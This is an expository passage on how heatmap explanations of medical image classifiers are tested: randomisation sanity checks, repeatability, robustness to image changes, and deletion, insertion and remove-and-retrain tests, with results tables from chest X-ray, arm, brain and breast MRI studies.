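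Despite these criticisms, the localisation test suits the many people who use heatmaps to locate disease rather than to explain a model. Arun and colleagues note that clinical researchers use them to find abnormalities, and large vendors of chest X-ray software display them to show where the disease is. A radiologist who follows a heatmap to the wrong part of the lung loses time or misses a nodule, even if the heatmap correctly shows that the model relied on a shortcut. Heatmaps used this way should be judged by how well they agree with the lesion, with the human benchmark as the standard.

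But Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants a location should train a detection or segmentation model. Radiologists have to draw boxes or outlines to train such models, while a classifier can learn from labels that software extracts from old reports. Whether the extra work is worthwhile will depend on the finding. In their tests, the network trained for localisation scored 0.404 on pneumothorax against 0.224 for the best heatmap, but only 0.596 against 0.519 on pneumonia.

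## Randomisation and stability tests: does the heatmap depend on the model, and does it repeat?

A localisation test compares a heatmap with a radiologist's drawing without examining the model, so a procedure that ignored the model could still do well on it. An edge detector, for example, marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier or training data. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared an edge detector's output with heatmaps for a photograph classifier and found that some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to it. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the border of the heart and perhaps the margin of a collapsed lung, and a clinician could easily mistake the result for an explanation of the diagnosis.

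### Replacing the learned weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned. The randomisation test destroys them in stages and checks whether the heatmap changes:

1. Compute the heatmap of an image from the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers.
3. Compute the heatmap of the same image again and measure how similar it is to the original.
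4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.

Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages on Inception v3, a common convolutional network. By the last stage, the network is only guessing. If the heatmap still looks the same, it must come from the image, the network's architecture or the attribution method. Such a heatmap can't explain what the model learned. In the earlier example of a pneumonia model that relies on a metal letter, it would look the same for a network that had never seen an X-ray, so it could not expose the shortcut.

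A second version of the test randomises the data. The researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If this network's heatmaps match those of a network trained on the original labels, the heatmap method does not reflect the relation between images and labels.

The usual measure of similarity is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch:

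$$\text{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{2\,\bar a\,\bar b + c}{\bar a^2+\bar b^2+c}\cdot\frac{2\operatorname{cov}(A,B)+d}{\operatorname{var}(A)+\operatorname{var}(B)+d}$$

$\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the two maps' average heat in a patch, var is each map's variance there, cov is the covariance between them, and $c$ and $d$ are small constants. The first factor is close to 1 if the two patches have about the same average heat, and the second if their heat rises and falls in the same places. Suppose both patches have the same average, each has a variance of 0.04, and their covariance is 0.03. Ignoring the constants, SSIM is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. With no covariance, it would be about 0. Where both maps are blank, only the constants remain and SSIM is exactly 1. Two maps with large blank areas can therefore get a high score even if their hot spots are in different places.

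Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the original test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, because the method multiplies a gradient by the pixel values, which preserve the outline even when the gradient is random. But the signs of the pixel scores became scrambled almost immediately, a change that a reader would miss if they saw only the size of the scores.

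The choice of similarity measure also mattered for Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, but when they measured similarity with SSIM on Inception v3, its score stayed about as high as those of the two methods that failed.

### Which methods passed on X-rays

A tester using SSIM has to decide how far it must fall for a method to pass. Arun and colleagues set a separate pass mark for each attribution method: the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of heatmaps from the trained network, each pair made from two different X-rays. A method passed if the SSIM between its original heatmaps and those from the fully randomised network was below this mark. The reasoning is that randomising the network should change a heatmap at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray does.

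Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, applied the same kind of assessment to X-rays of arms and hands, with abnormalities such as fractures, arthritis and metal implants. The group had presented results from the same image collection at a 2022 conference, in *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*. The table's two chest columns give the SSIM after full randomisation, then the pass mark.

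| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia | Arm and hand, 2022 | Arm and hand, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.250 / 0.239, fail | 0.173 / 0.200, pass | pass | pass |
| Smoothed gradients | 0.565 / 0.314, fail | 0.253 / 0.315, pass | fail | pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 / 0.239, fail | 0.230 / 0.212, fail | pass | pass |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 / 0.501, fail | 0.324 / 0.600, pass | pass | fail |
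| Grad-CAM | 0.430 / 0.435, pass | 0.369 / 0.542, pass | fail | pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 / 0.631, fail | 0.723 / 0.646, fail | fail | pass |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 / 0.359, pass | 0.234 / 0.299, pass | not tested | not tested |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 / 0.627, pass | 0.494 / 0.564, pass | not tested | not tested |

Each of the six methods that both groups tested passed at least once and failed at least once. XRAI, the best at localisation in both studies, failed on both chest collections but passed in the 2024 results. Smoothed integrated gradients passed in 2022 but was the only method to fail in 2024, on images from the same collection. Guided backpropagation failed on photographs but passed on chest X-rays.

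Two of these passes were so narrow that it would be fairer to call them ties. Grad-CAM passed on pneumothorax by 0.005. The SSIM values of the random pairs had a standard deviation of about 0.1, so their average over 50 pairs is uncertain by about 0.015. Another draw of pairs could have reversed the result. Guided backpropagation passed by 0.004, and its SSIM stayed above the threshold until the last layer was randomised.

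XRAI's failures on chest X-rays are much clearer, and its use of segments probably explains them. The segment outlines come from the image, so changing the model's weights can change only how the segments are ranked. The heatmap can still depend on the model through this ranking, but a large part of what the viewer sees would be there without the model.

The pass mark is also easier to meet for methods whose heatmaps look much the same for every patient. Smoothed integrated gradients had a pass mark of 0.600 on pneumonia, three times that of plain gradients, and so passed easily. Yet replacing the learned weights with random ones changed both smoothed methods' heatmaps and made them better at locating pneumonia, as the localisation results showed.

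A test result therefore applies to a method only with a particular network, set of images and pass mark. A pass for Grad-CAM in a published table does not show that it will pass on a new model, but anyone who has the new model's weights can easily repeat the test.

A heatmap can also pass the randomisation test and still be of little use. Chapagai and colleagues found that randomising only the final classification layer made the Grad-CAM maps of both their chest X-ray models unlike the originals. The maps therefore depended on what the models had learned, but they were almost no help in spotting false alarms.

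### Tasks, noise and leftover structure

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a sound method fail the randomisation test. Many test photographs show one object in the middle. A correct heatmap for a trained network will highlight that object, and a random network's heatmap may well highlight it too because there is little else in the picture. The method then fails the test because the two maps match.

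They therefore designed tasks in which the correct heatmap should differ from a random network's. In one, they joined two small photographs into one image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for the random network and only the espresso for the trained one. In another, they added simple shapes to handwritten digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Each network's heatmaps highlighted the object that network had to name. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed on these tasks.

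The evidence is mostly example pictures from artificial tasks, but the argument also applies to X-rays. The heart is one of the largest and most distinct shapes on a chest X-ray, so a random network's heatmap may well highlight it. A test on cardiomegaly could then reject a sound method. A small nodule is probably a fairer test because a random network's heatmap is unlikely to single it out.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) provides some contrary evidence. It repeated the checks and found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomisation. Guided backpropagation does modify them, so the photographs may not fully explain the original doubts about it. However, some of these comparisons used only ten images.

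SSIM has a different problem. Two maps of random speckle have no covariance, so their SSIM is close to 0, the best possible result on this test. A method that drew a new random picture each time would therefore get an excellent score, even though it explained nothing. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. If the average heat of each patch is fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero.

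The gradients of deep networks look a lot like noise, which may partly explain why plain gradients do well on the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each heatmap ranked highest and measured the drop in the model's output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients on this measure, although it did worse on the randomisation test.

Their other objection is that randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If these layers don't respond to some part of the image, no layer above them can, whether its weights are learned or random. In one example, Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a network and randomised the rest. Across several photographs, areas such as grass, skin and the surface of a lake had little heat before and after randomisation, as they should in a faithful heatmap.

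Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups have the same number of signals, and every signal in one is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. If random weights give the strong group a positive total, the formula in their paper implies that the weak group's total will exceed it only about 3% of the time. Heatmaps will therefore often keep highlighting the same places.

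Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network and found that its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. The model had barely changed, so its heatmap shouldn't have changed much either.

They conclude that the test can show only whether randomisation has any effect on the heatmap, and can't rank the methods that pass. They accept the basic principle of Adebayo and colleagues, as do Yona and Greenfeld. But used this way, the test excludes very little, since even XRAI's maps changed somewhat on the chest X-rays.

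Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test instead. One of their two versions averages the heatmaps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes much of the speckle. It also randomises from the bottom up, starting with the filtering layers. With less speckle, the gradient-based methods did worse, and the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

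The other version drops SSIM and asks how much more disordered the heatmap becomes when the whole network is random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{b} p_b \log p_b$$

Here $e$ is the original heatmap, $\hat e$ is the heatmap from the random network, and $p_b$ is the share of pixels whose score falls in bin $b$ of a histogram. A method that outputs pure noise no longer gains an advantage, because its maps are equally disordered before and after randomisation. Under this version, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients, the reverse of the 2018 result.

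But a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. If randomisation moved a hot spot from the right lung to the left without changing its shape, $q$ would be zero, as though the heatmap had not changed. The revised tests were also only a little more consistent than the original. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in different settings, and the histogram version between 0.55 and 0.74. The heatmaps from all ten methods changed to some degree under randomisation, so all ten methods passed the yes-or-no test.

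It seems best to randomise the whole network, look at the signed heatmaps as well as the scores, and include a map of pure noise as a control. If the heatmap barely changes after randomisation, that is a strong reason to distrust the method on that model, unless the image contains only one thing to highlight. A related check for image-text models changes the prompt instead of the weights.

### Should a retrained model give the same heatmap?

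Arun and colleagues also measured how heatmaps change when one trained network replaces another. To test *repeatability*, they trained the same architecture twice and compared the two networks' heatmaps for each X-ray. To test *reproducibility*, they compared heatmaps from Inception v3 with those from a DenseNet-121. The networks had similar accuracy on each disease.

Smoothed gradients had the lowest repeatability, with an SSIM of 0.176 on pneumothorax and 0.270 on pneumonia, and XRAI had the highest, with 0.643 and 0.836. XRAI also had the highest reproducibility, at 0.487 and 0.754. The researchers required an SSIM above 0.5, the midpoint of the scale. On pneumothorax, only XRAI and guided Grad-CAM exceeded this threshold for repeatability, and no method did for reproducibility.

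For comparison, two networks trained to outline pneumothorax agreed almost perfectly, with an SSIM of 0.976. Part of this agreement is probably due to the blank area that both outlines share, since a small pneumothorax leaves most of the image blank and this raises SSIM. For pneumonia, the SSIM was 0.802, slightly below XRAI's.

A fixed threshold of 0.5 makes little sense for a measure whose normal level differs so much between methods. The randomisation test provides better reference points, and using them changes the conclusions considerably.

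| SSIM between heatmaps | XRAI, pneumothorax | XRAI, pneumonia | Smoothed gradients, pneumothorax | Smoothed gradients, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same X-ray, network trained twice | 0.643 | 0.836 | 0.176 | 0.270 |
| Same X-ray, trained and random network | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.565 | 0.253 |
| Different X-rays, same trained network | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.314 | 0.315 |

XRAI passed the repeatability test on pneumothorax. But its heatmaps of the same X-ray from two separately trained networks were hardly more alike than one network's heatmaps of two different X-rays, and they were less alike than heatmaps from a trained network and a random one. On pneumonia, the heatmaps from the two trained networks were more alike than those in either control comparison, so the similarity seems to reflect something both networks had learned. With smoothed gradients, heatmaps of the same X-ray from two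 trained networks were less alike than one network's heatmaps of two different X-rays.

Venkatesh and colleagues measured the overlap of the highlighted areas (IoU) instead of SSIM. Repeatability ranged from 0.427 for smoothed gradients to 0.551 for integrated gradients, and reproducibility from 0.250 for smoothed gradients to 0.502 for XRAI. All the methods scored below the radiologists' average of 0.613.

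Agreement between radiologists is an odd standard for heatmaps, though. The radiologists were all asked to mark the abnormality, so they should agree. A heatmap should mark what a particular model used, and two models may use different things. One network might detect a pneumothorax by the edge of the collapsed lung, and another by the chest tube. They could be equally accurate, but faithful heatmaps of them would differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that two models need not share an explanation, though they consider some agreement desirable.

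The axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues requires identical heatmaps only for networks that give the same output on every possible input. Two networks with similar accuracy can disagree about many patients, so the axiom also doesn't establish whether their heatmaps should match.

Low repeatability is therefore weak evidence against an attribution method, but it is a better argument against the common practice of using heatmaps to locate disease. If retraining moves the hot spot while accuracy stays the same, the hot spot can't mark the disease in both versions of the model. A hospital that updates its software may find that the heatmaps have changed although the diagnoses haven't, and it should check whether the new model relies on different evidence. Running the same method twice on the same model and image is a stricter test, because any difference comes from the method's own randomness.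 Using more samples should reduce that difference.

### Small changes to the image

Hospitals compress images and scanners add noise, but the heatmap should stay nearly the same if neither affects what the model relies on. *CAMEO* (2026) added imperceptible noise to 3,000 skin photographs and recomputed their Grad-CAM maps. The average SSIM with the original map was 0.758, and for 24.8% of the images it was below 0.7, the study's limit for a stable explanation. That limit is a matter of choice, and SSIM alone doesn't show whether the model's output also changed, but a quarter is still a large share for noise this slight.

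Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues ran a broader test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, using ten attribution methods, eight networks and three collections of medical images. They applied JPEG compression, speckle noise and reduced contrast to the images. The heatmaps were often unstable, and no method was best in every respect. Some methods kept highlighting the same area while the values of individual pixels changed, and others did the reverse. The area probably matters more to a radiologist. They added a measure that compares neighbourhoods instead of single pixels, because a highlighted spot that shifts by a few pixels still points to the same structure.

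Such studies usually treat any change in the heatmap as a fault, even if the model's answer changed with it. Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, therefore measure the two together. For each image $i$ they record the model's prediction $p_i$ and heatmap $m_i$, alter the image slightly, and record the new values $p'_i$ and $m'_i$. The prediction-saliency correlation is

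$$\text{PSC} = \operatorname{corr}_i\big(D(p_i, p'_i),\; D(m_i, m'_i)\big)$$

where $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. A PSC near 1 means that heatmaps change most where predictions change most. A PSC near 0 means that the two changes are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues regard values above 0.5 as high.

They tested seven attribution methods on two networks that detect five findings on chest X-rays, using images with small, designed changes. In one experiment, the prediction changed while the heatmap stayed similar. In the other, the heatmap changed while the prediction stayed the same. The table gives the range across both networks and all seven methods.

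| | Prediction altered | Heatmap altered |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve (originally 0.88) | 0.01–0.05 | 0.88 |
| SSIM with the original heatmap | 0.76–0.88 | 0.32–0.54 |
| PSC | 0.02–0.26 | 0.01–0.13 |

In one X-ray, the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, but the heatmaps changed little. In the other experiment, the heat moved to an arbitrary corner of the image, although the models remained just as accurate. Experiments on brain MRI gave similar results.

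The PSC values are less informative than they seem, because a correlation needs variation in both quantities and each experiment was designed to keep either the predictions or the heatmaps nearly constant. Low values were therefore likely from the start, and they describe a worst case, not the images a hospital normally sees. PSC would be more informative on ordinary variation, such as the compression and noise that Repetto and colleagues studied, where both predictions and heatmaps can change.

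An unchanged heatmap can also be correct when the prediction flips, because the same patch of lung may still decide the answer, but in the other direction. Software also commonly rescales each heatmap so that its hottest point is red, which hides any overall loss of evidence. A finding predicted at 2% can then look just like one predicted at 67%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype without access to its internals. The altered images lowered its area under the ROC curve by 8.6% on average over four findings, while the SSIM of its heatmaps stayed above 0.88. This drop was much smaller than for the researchers' own networks, but the heatmaps were no better at revealing it.

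To test whether people could see the changes, Zhang and colleagues showed two physicians 270 pairs of X-rays, each an original and its altered copy, and asked which was altered. Both physicians had first practised on 150 labelled pairs. The one with 15 years of experience in chest imaging was right 121 times (44.8%), and the one with two years was right 63 times (23.3%). The researchers conclude that the changes are hard to spot and suggest that experience helps.

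The lower score of 63, however, is too far below the 135 or so correct answers expected from guessing to be bad luck. Unless the physicians could leave pairs unanswered, the less experienced one must have noticed some difference and usually mistaken the original for the altered copy. The study therefore shows that neither physician could reliably identify the altered image, but it doesn't show that the two images looked the same.

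In 2026, *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* extended the concern to models that match images with text. Across several versions of CLIP and several attribution methods, imperceptible changes to everyday photographs moved the heatmaps to irrelevant regions without changing the prediction. Even much larger changes did not move the heatmaps in this way when they were designed only to change the prediction. A heatmap that is stable under one kind of disturbance may therefore move under another, so researchers who claim stability should name the disturbance they tried.

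## Perturbation tests: does hiding the highlighted region change the output?

If a heatmap marks the evidence behind a diagnosis, hiding the marked area should lower the model's confidence in the diagnosis more than hiding an unmarked area of the same size. Perturbation tests check this. They don't compare the heatmap with a radiologist's box, so a heatmap that exposes a shortcut can pass. In the earlier pneumonia example, covering the metal letter would lower the model's confidence, so a heatmap that marks the letter would score well. The main difficulty is that covering part of an image can add new features to it.

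### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two usual versions of the test together with RISE. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Divide the image into patches and rank them by their heat.
2. Record the model's confidence in its answer on the full image.
3. Hide the hottest patch and record the confidence again, then hide the next hottest as well, and continue until no patch is left.
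4. Plot confidence against the share of the image hidden, and take the area under the curve.

With $c_k$ for the confidence after hiding $k$ of $n$ patches, the area is

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{c_{k-1}+c_k}{2}$$

Suppose an image has four patches.

| Patches hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap's order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
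| Random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

In the heatmap's order, the average confidences for the four steps are 0.7, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15, and their mean is 0.375. Lower is better, because a good heatmap ranks the important patches early. The 0.375 is hard to interpret without comparing it to the 0.55, because a model that starts with a confidence of 0.5 will have a small area whatever the order.

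The insertion test instead starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and restores the hottest patches first, so a larger area is better. If both tests use the same fill, a random order should give about the same area in each, because the visible patches are a random selection at every stage. The insertion area minus the deletion area is then about zero for a random order, and a heatmap with a negative difference does worse than chance.

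*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion favours heatmaps that sharply mark the decisive spots, while insertion favours more spread-out heatmaps that also include secondary information. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and at first stays close to it, whereas insertion starts from a black image.

Occlusion and RISE also have an advantage on this test because they build their heatmaps in nearly the same way as the test scores them. This advantage is larger if the heatmap and the test use the same fill.

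### The missing evidence or the patch itself?

A black square on a scan is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall even if the square covers nothing important.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in everyday photographs with the average colour, and a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

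The resulting errors are also systematic. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches in a photograph of a flatworm. A convolutional network then classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. The pattern of missing patches was itself driving the classification, a distortion the researchers call missingness bias.

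It occurs in medical images too. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a transformer correctly classified as "tumor". When they blacked out patches away from the tumour, the answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still fully visible. Across many scans, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when they spared the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. Almost any heatmap for a "tumor" prediction would therefore score well on a deletion test of this model, because hiding almost any part of the scan lowers the model's confidence in "tumor".

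Black is also a poor fill for chest X-rays because air looks dark on them. A black patch over the lung could resemble a pneumothorax, so hiding the true site of the disease might leave the model's confidence in that diagnosis unchanged or even raise it.

A random control doesn't fully solve the problem, because the shape of the hidden area also matters. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that scattered random holes can disturb a model more than orderly removal does. Hiding the compact hot spots of a sound heatmap can therefore change the output less than hiding random pixels.

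### Other ways of hiding, and their costs

Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem with remove and retrain (ROAR). They removed the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. If accuracy drops, the removed pixels must have held information that the rest of the image did not.

They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone. With retraining on photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of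 a heatmap, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. With 18 ways of ranking pixels, five levels of removal, three datasets and five repetitions, the study needed 1,350 training runs. ROAR also measures the accuracy of retrained networks rather than the network that needs explaining. Suppose a pneumothorax model relies on the chest tube, and its heatmap correctly marks the tube. After ROAR removes the tube from every image, a retrained network can learn to use the edge of the collapsed lung instead. Accuracy then stays high, so ROAR gives the correct heatmap a bad score.

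Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in retraining, which is that the shape of the hole can give away the answer. Imagine a task of telling fluid in the left lung from fluid in the right. A good heatmap hides the fluid, but the grey area is now on the same side, and a retrained network can read the answer from that. With $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask, $x'$ for the altered image and $I$ for shared information, they write

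$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The test should measure only the first term on the right, which is the class information in the pixels that remain. The second term is the class information in the mask's shape. The third term cancels the second if the mask is hard to detect in the altered image, but a constant grey fill makes the mask obvious, so the third term is zero.

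Their method, remove and debias (ROAD), therefore makes the mask hard to see. It sets each hidden pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. With this fill, retraining changed the results so little that they could skip it, which saves up to 99% of the computation. That makes ROAD practical for routine use, but it turns a large hidden area into a smooth blur, which on a chest X-ray could resemble the haze of a consolidation.

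Neither ROAR nor ROAD removes the effect of the removed region's shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the heatmaps before testing them. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. This seems to be because a compact hole destroys more content than scattered pixels do. On bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy with a random half of the pixels removed, but only 28% with a random rectangle of the same area removed.

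So scattered holes do more damage without retraining, whereas compact holes do more damage with it. A random control should therefore have the same kind of shape as the heatmap. The shuffled heatmap from the localisation tests, which belongs to another patient with the same finding, would work well because it comes from the same method and is about as smooth.

Blurring the image instead of blacking it out avoids hard edges. Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred starting image for the insertion test because a region restored onto a plain canvas can look like a separate object. A classifier might label an oval region as a balloon, for example. For the deletion test they used a constant grey, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. Blur may therefore hide a nodule but not a large, low-contrast opacity.

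Inpainting uses a second, generative model to paint plausible content into the hole. The result looks more natural, but somebody has to train that model on suitable scans, and it may paint the finding back in or invent a new one. (Replacing a lesion with convincing healthy tissue is a counterfactual edit, which needs checks of its own.)

Transformers allow a cleaner solution, since they process an image as separate patches. The tester can remove a patch from the attention computation and leave the pixels alone. If $s_{ij}$ is the raw attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$, and $m_j$ is 0 for a hidden patch and 1 for a visible one, the attention weights become

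$$W_{ij} = \frac{m_j\, e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k m_k\, e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The hidden patch gets a weight of zero and the others share its portion. Jain and colleagues got the same effect by dropping the patch's token. Their transformer kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image gone. They then compared four LIME explanations (the model's own, two from other networks, and a random one) by how quickly removing the top regions changed the prediction. On the convolutional network, with black fill, all four did about equally well. On the transformer, the model's own explanation was clearly the best, and removing the random one's top regions had little effect.

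Attention masking requires a transformer whose code the tester can change, so it can't be used on convolutional networks or on models behind a vendor's interface. The mask must also apply from the first layer, because by later layers neighbouring tokens already contain some of the hidden patch's content.

When only the output scores are available, Sridhar and colleagues suggest correcting those instead. They fit a linear function, $R(z) = Wz + b$, that maps the model's raw class scores $z$ on masked images to its predictions on the complete images. For three classes, the function has only 12 parameters, and it often reduced the bias as much as retraining did. But they fit it to restore the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour, so it may also cancel some of the effect that the test is meant to detect.

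### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues tested how much the choice of fill matters on medical scans. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labeled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They split these into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The classifier was a slice transformer, which encodes each slice of the scan with a pretrained vision transformer and combines the slices with a second transformer.

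The comparison covered seven attribution methods, one of them (GMAR) in two versions. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only attention. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR weight the attention by the gradient of a class score. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM use feature maps. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies features and gradients cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first.

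The researchers hid patches in four ways. After standardising the pixel values, they filled patches with black (−10), white (+10) or the scan's own minimum brightness, or they used attention masking. The black and white values were both outside the range of any test scan. They hid the patches in steps of 5% and averaged the deletion areas over the three classes, with a lower area being better.

| Deletion area | Black | White | Minimum brightness | Attention masking |
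|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (both versions) | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Lead of the best method over random | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.176 |

With black fill, the heatmaps rank patches hardly better than a random order does. The best heatmap beats random by 0.009, with overlapping confidence intervals, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the same heatmaps of the same model beat random by up to 0.176, and the intervals are far apart. Even a random order of black fill lowers the average confidence to 0.355, close to the one third that an uninformed model would give each of three classes. The first few black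 patches probably ruin the prediction, so the order of the rest hardly matters.

The ranking of methods is quite stable across fills, although Poolpol and colleagues conclude that it depends strongly on the fill. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM take the top two places under every fill, and HiResCAM is last of the methods each time. Gradient attention rollout is first under black, Grad-CAM is first under white and minimum brightness, and they tie under attention masking. The two differ by at most 0.010, well within the uncertainty. The fill does change how far the methods are from chance. The paper gives GMAR's area with attention masking as 0.412 in one table and about 0.446 in another. With the higher value, HiResCAM would no longer be last there.

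The minimum-brightness fill separates the heatmaps from random nearly as well as attention masking does, and it doesn't require altering the model. It probably works because the model has often encountered the darkest value in a scan. The problem with the black fill may have been its extreme value more than the use of a constant.

The other measures gave broadly similar results. On insertion under attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.637, gradient attention rollout 0.621 and a random order 0.505. Gradient attention rollout was slightly ahead when only the first 30% of patches were removed. Its area over that range works out to an average confidence of 0.37, compared with 0.58 for a random order.

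The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. This doesn't invalidate the test, since a heatmap can be faithful to a poor model, but the ranking of methods may not hold for a model good enough for clinical use. Many of the confidence scores that fell during deletion were for scans the model had misclassified, and a weak model may use vague cues spread over the breast, which would favour some methods over others. The results also don't show whether faithful heatmaps mark cancers. The classifier did best on malignant scans but still detected only 53% of them.

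### Maps for one class and maps for all classes

A deletion test that tracks confidence in one class favours methods that use that class to compute the heatmap, as Grad-CAM does and attention rollout doesn't. Poolpol and colleagues therefore made class-independent versions of the gradient-based methods by averaging the heatmaps for the three classes. They also used absolute gradients, because the usual step of setting negative values to zero would have discarded evidence against a class. The table gives the deletion areas under attention masking.

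| Method | Map for one class | Average over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR (first version) | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Last-layer attention | none | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | none | 0.413 |

A random order scores 0.512. Grad-CAM, one of the two best methods for a single class, becomes the worst when averaged and falls well behind plain attention. The researchers infer that class-specific methods do better partly because they are given the class. That is plausible, but the averaged versions also take absolute values, which alone may have hurt Grad-CAM. Grad-SAM, HiResCAM and GMAR hardly change, which suggests that their maps look much alike across classes and would be of little use to a clinician who asks why the model said "malignant".

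Knowing the class is a legitimate advantage for that question. The averaged maps are the right comparison when the question is which parts of the scan the model uses at all. A fair benchmark therefore reports the two groups separately.

### When random masks win

In other medical tests, established methods have done worse than chance. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* used an insertion test on a network that distinguishes three types of brain tumour with an F1 score of 0.95 (F1 combines precision and recall). The test restores the marked pixels to a blurred scan and plots the network's output against the amount of information in the image, with higher values being better.

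| Area under the curve | Brain MRI | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 0.705 | 0.683 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.536 | 0.735 |
| XRAI | 0.574 | 0.610 |
| Score-CAM | 0.579 | 0.491 |

No method beat the random mask on brain MRI. On chest X-rays, the only methods that beat it were guided integrated gradients (a less noisy variant of integrated gradients) and the plain version, at 0.711. Score-CAM, which weights feature maps by the model's scores on masked images, did not beat it on either, although its heatmaps were among those that looked best to the researchers.

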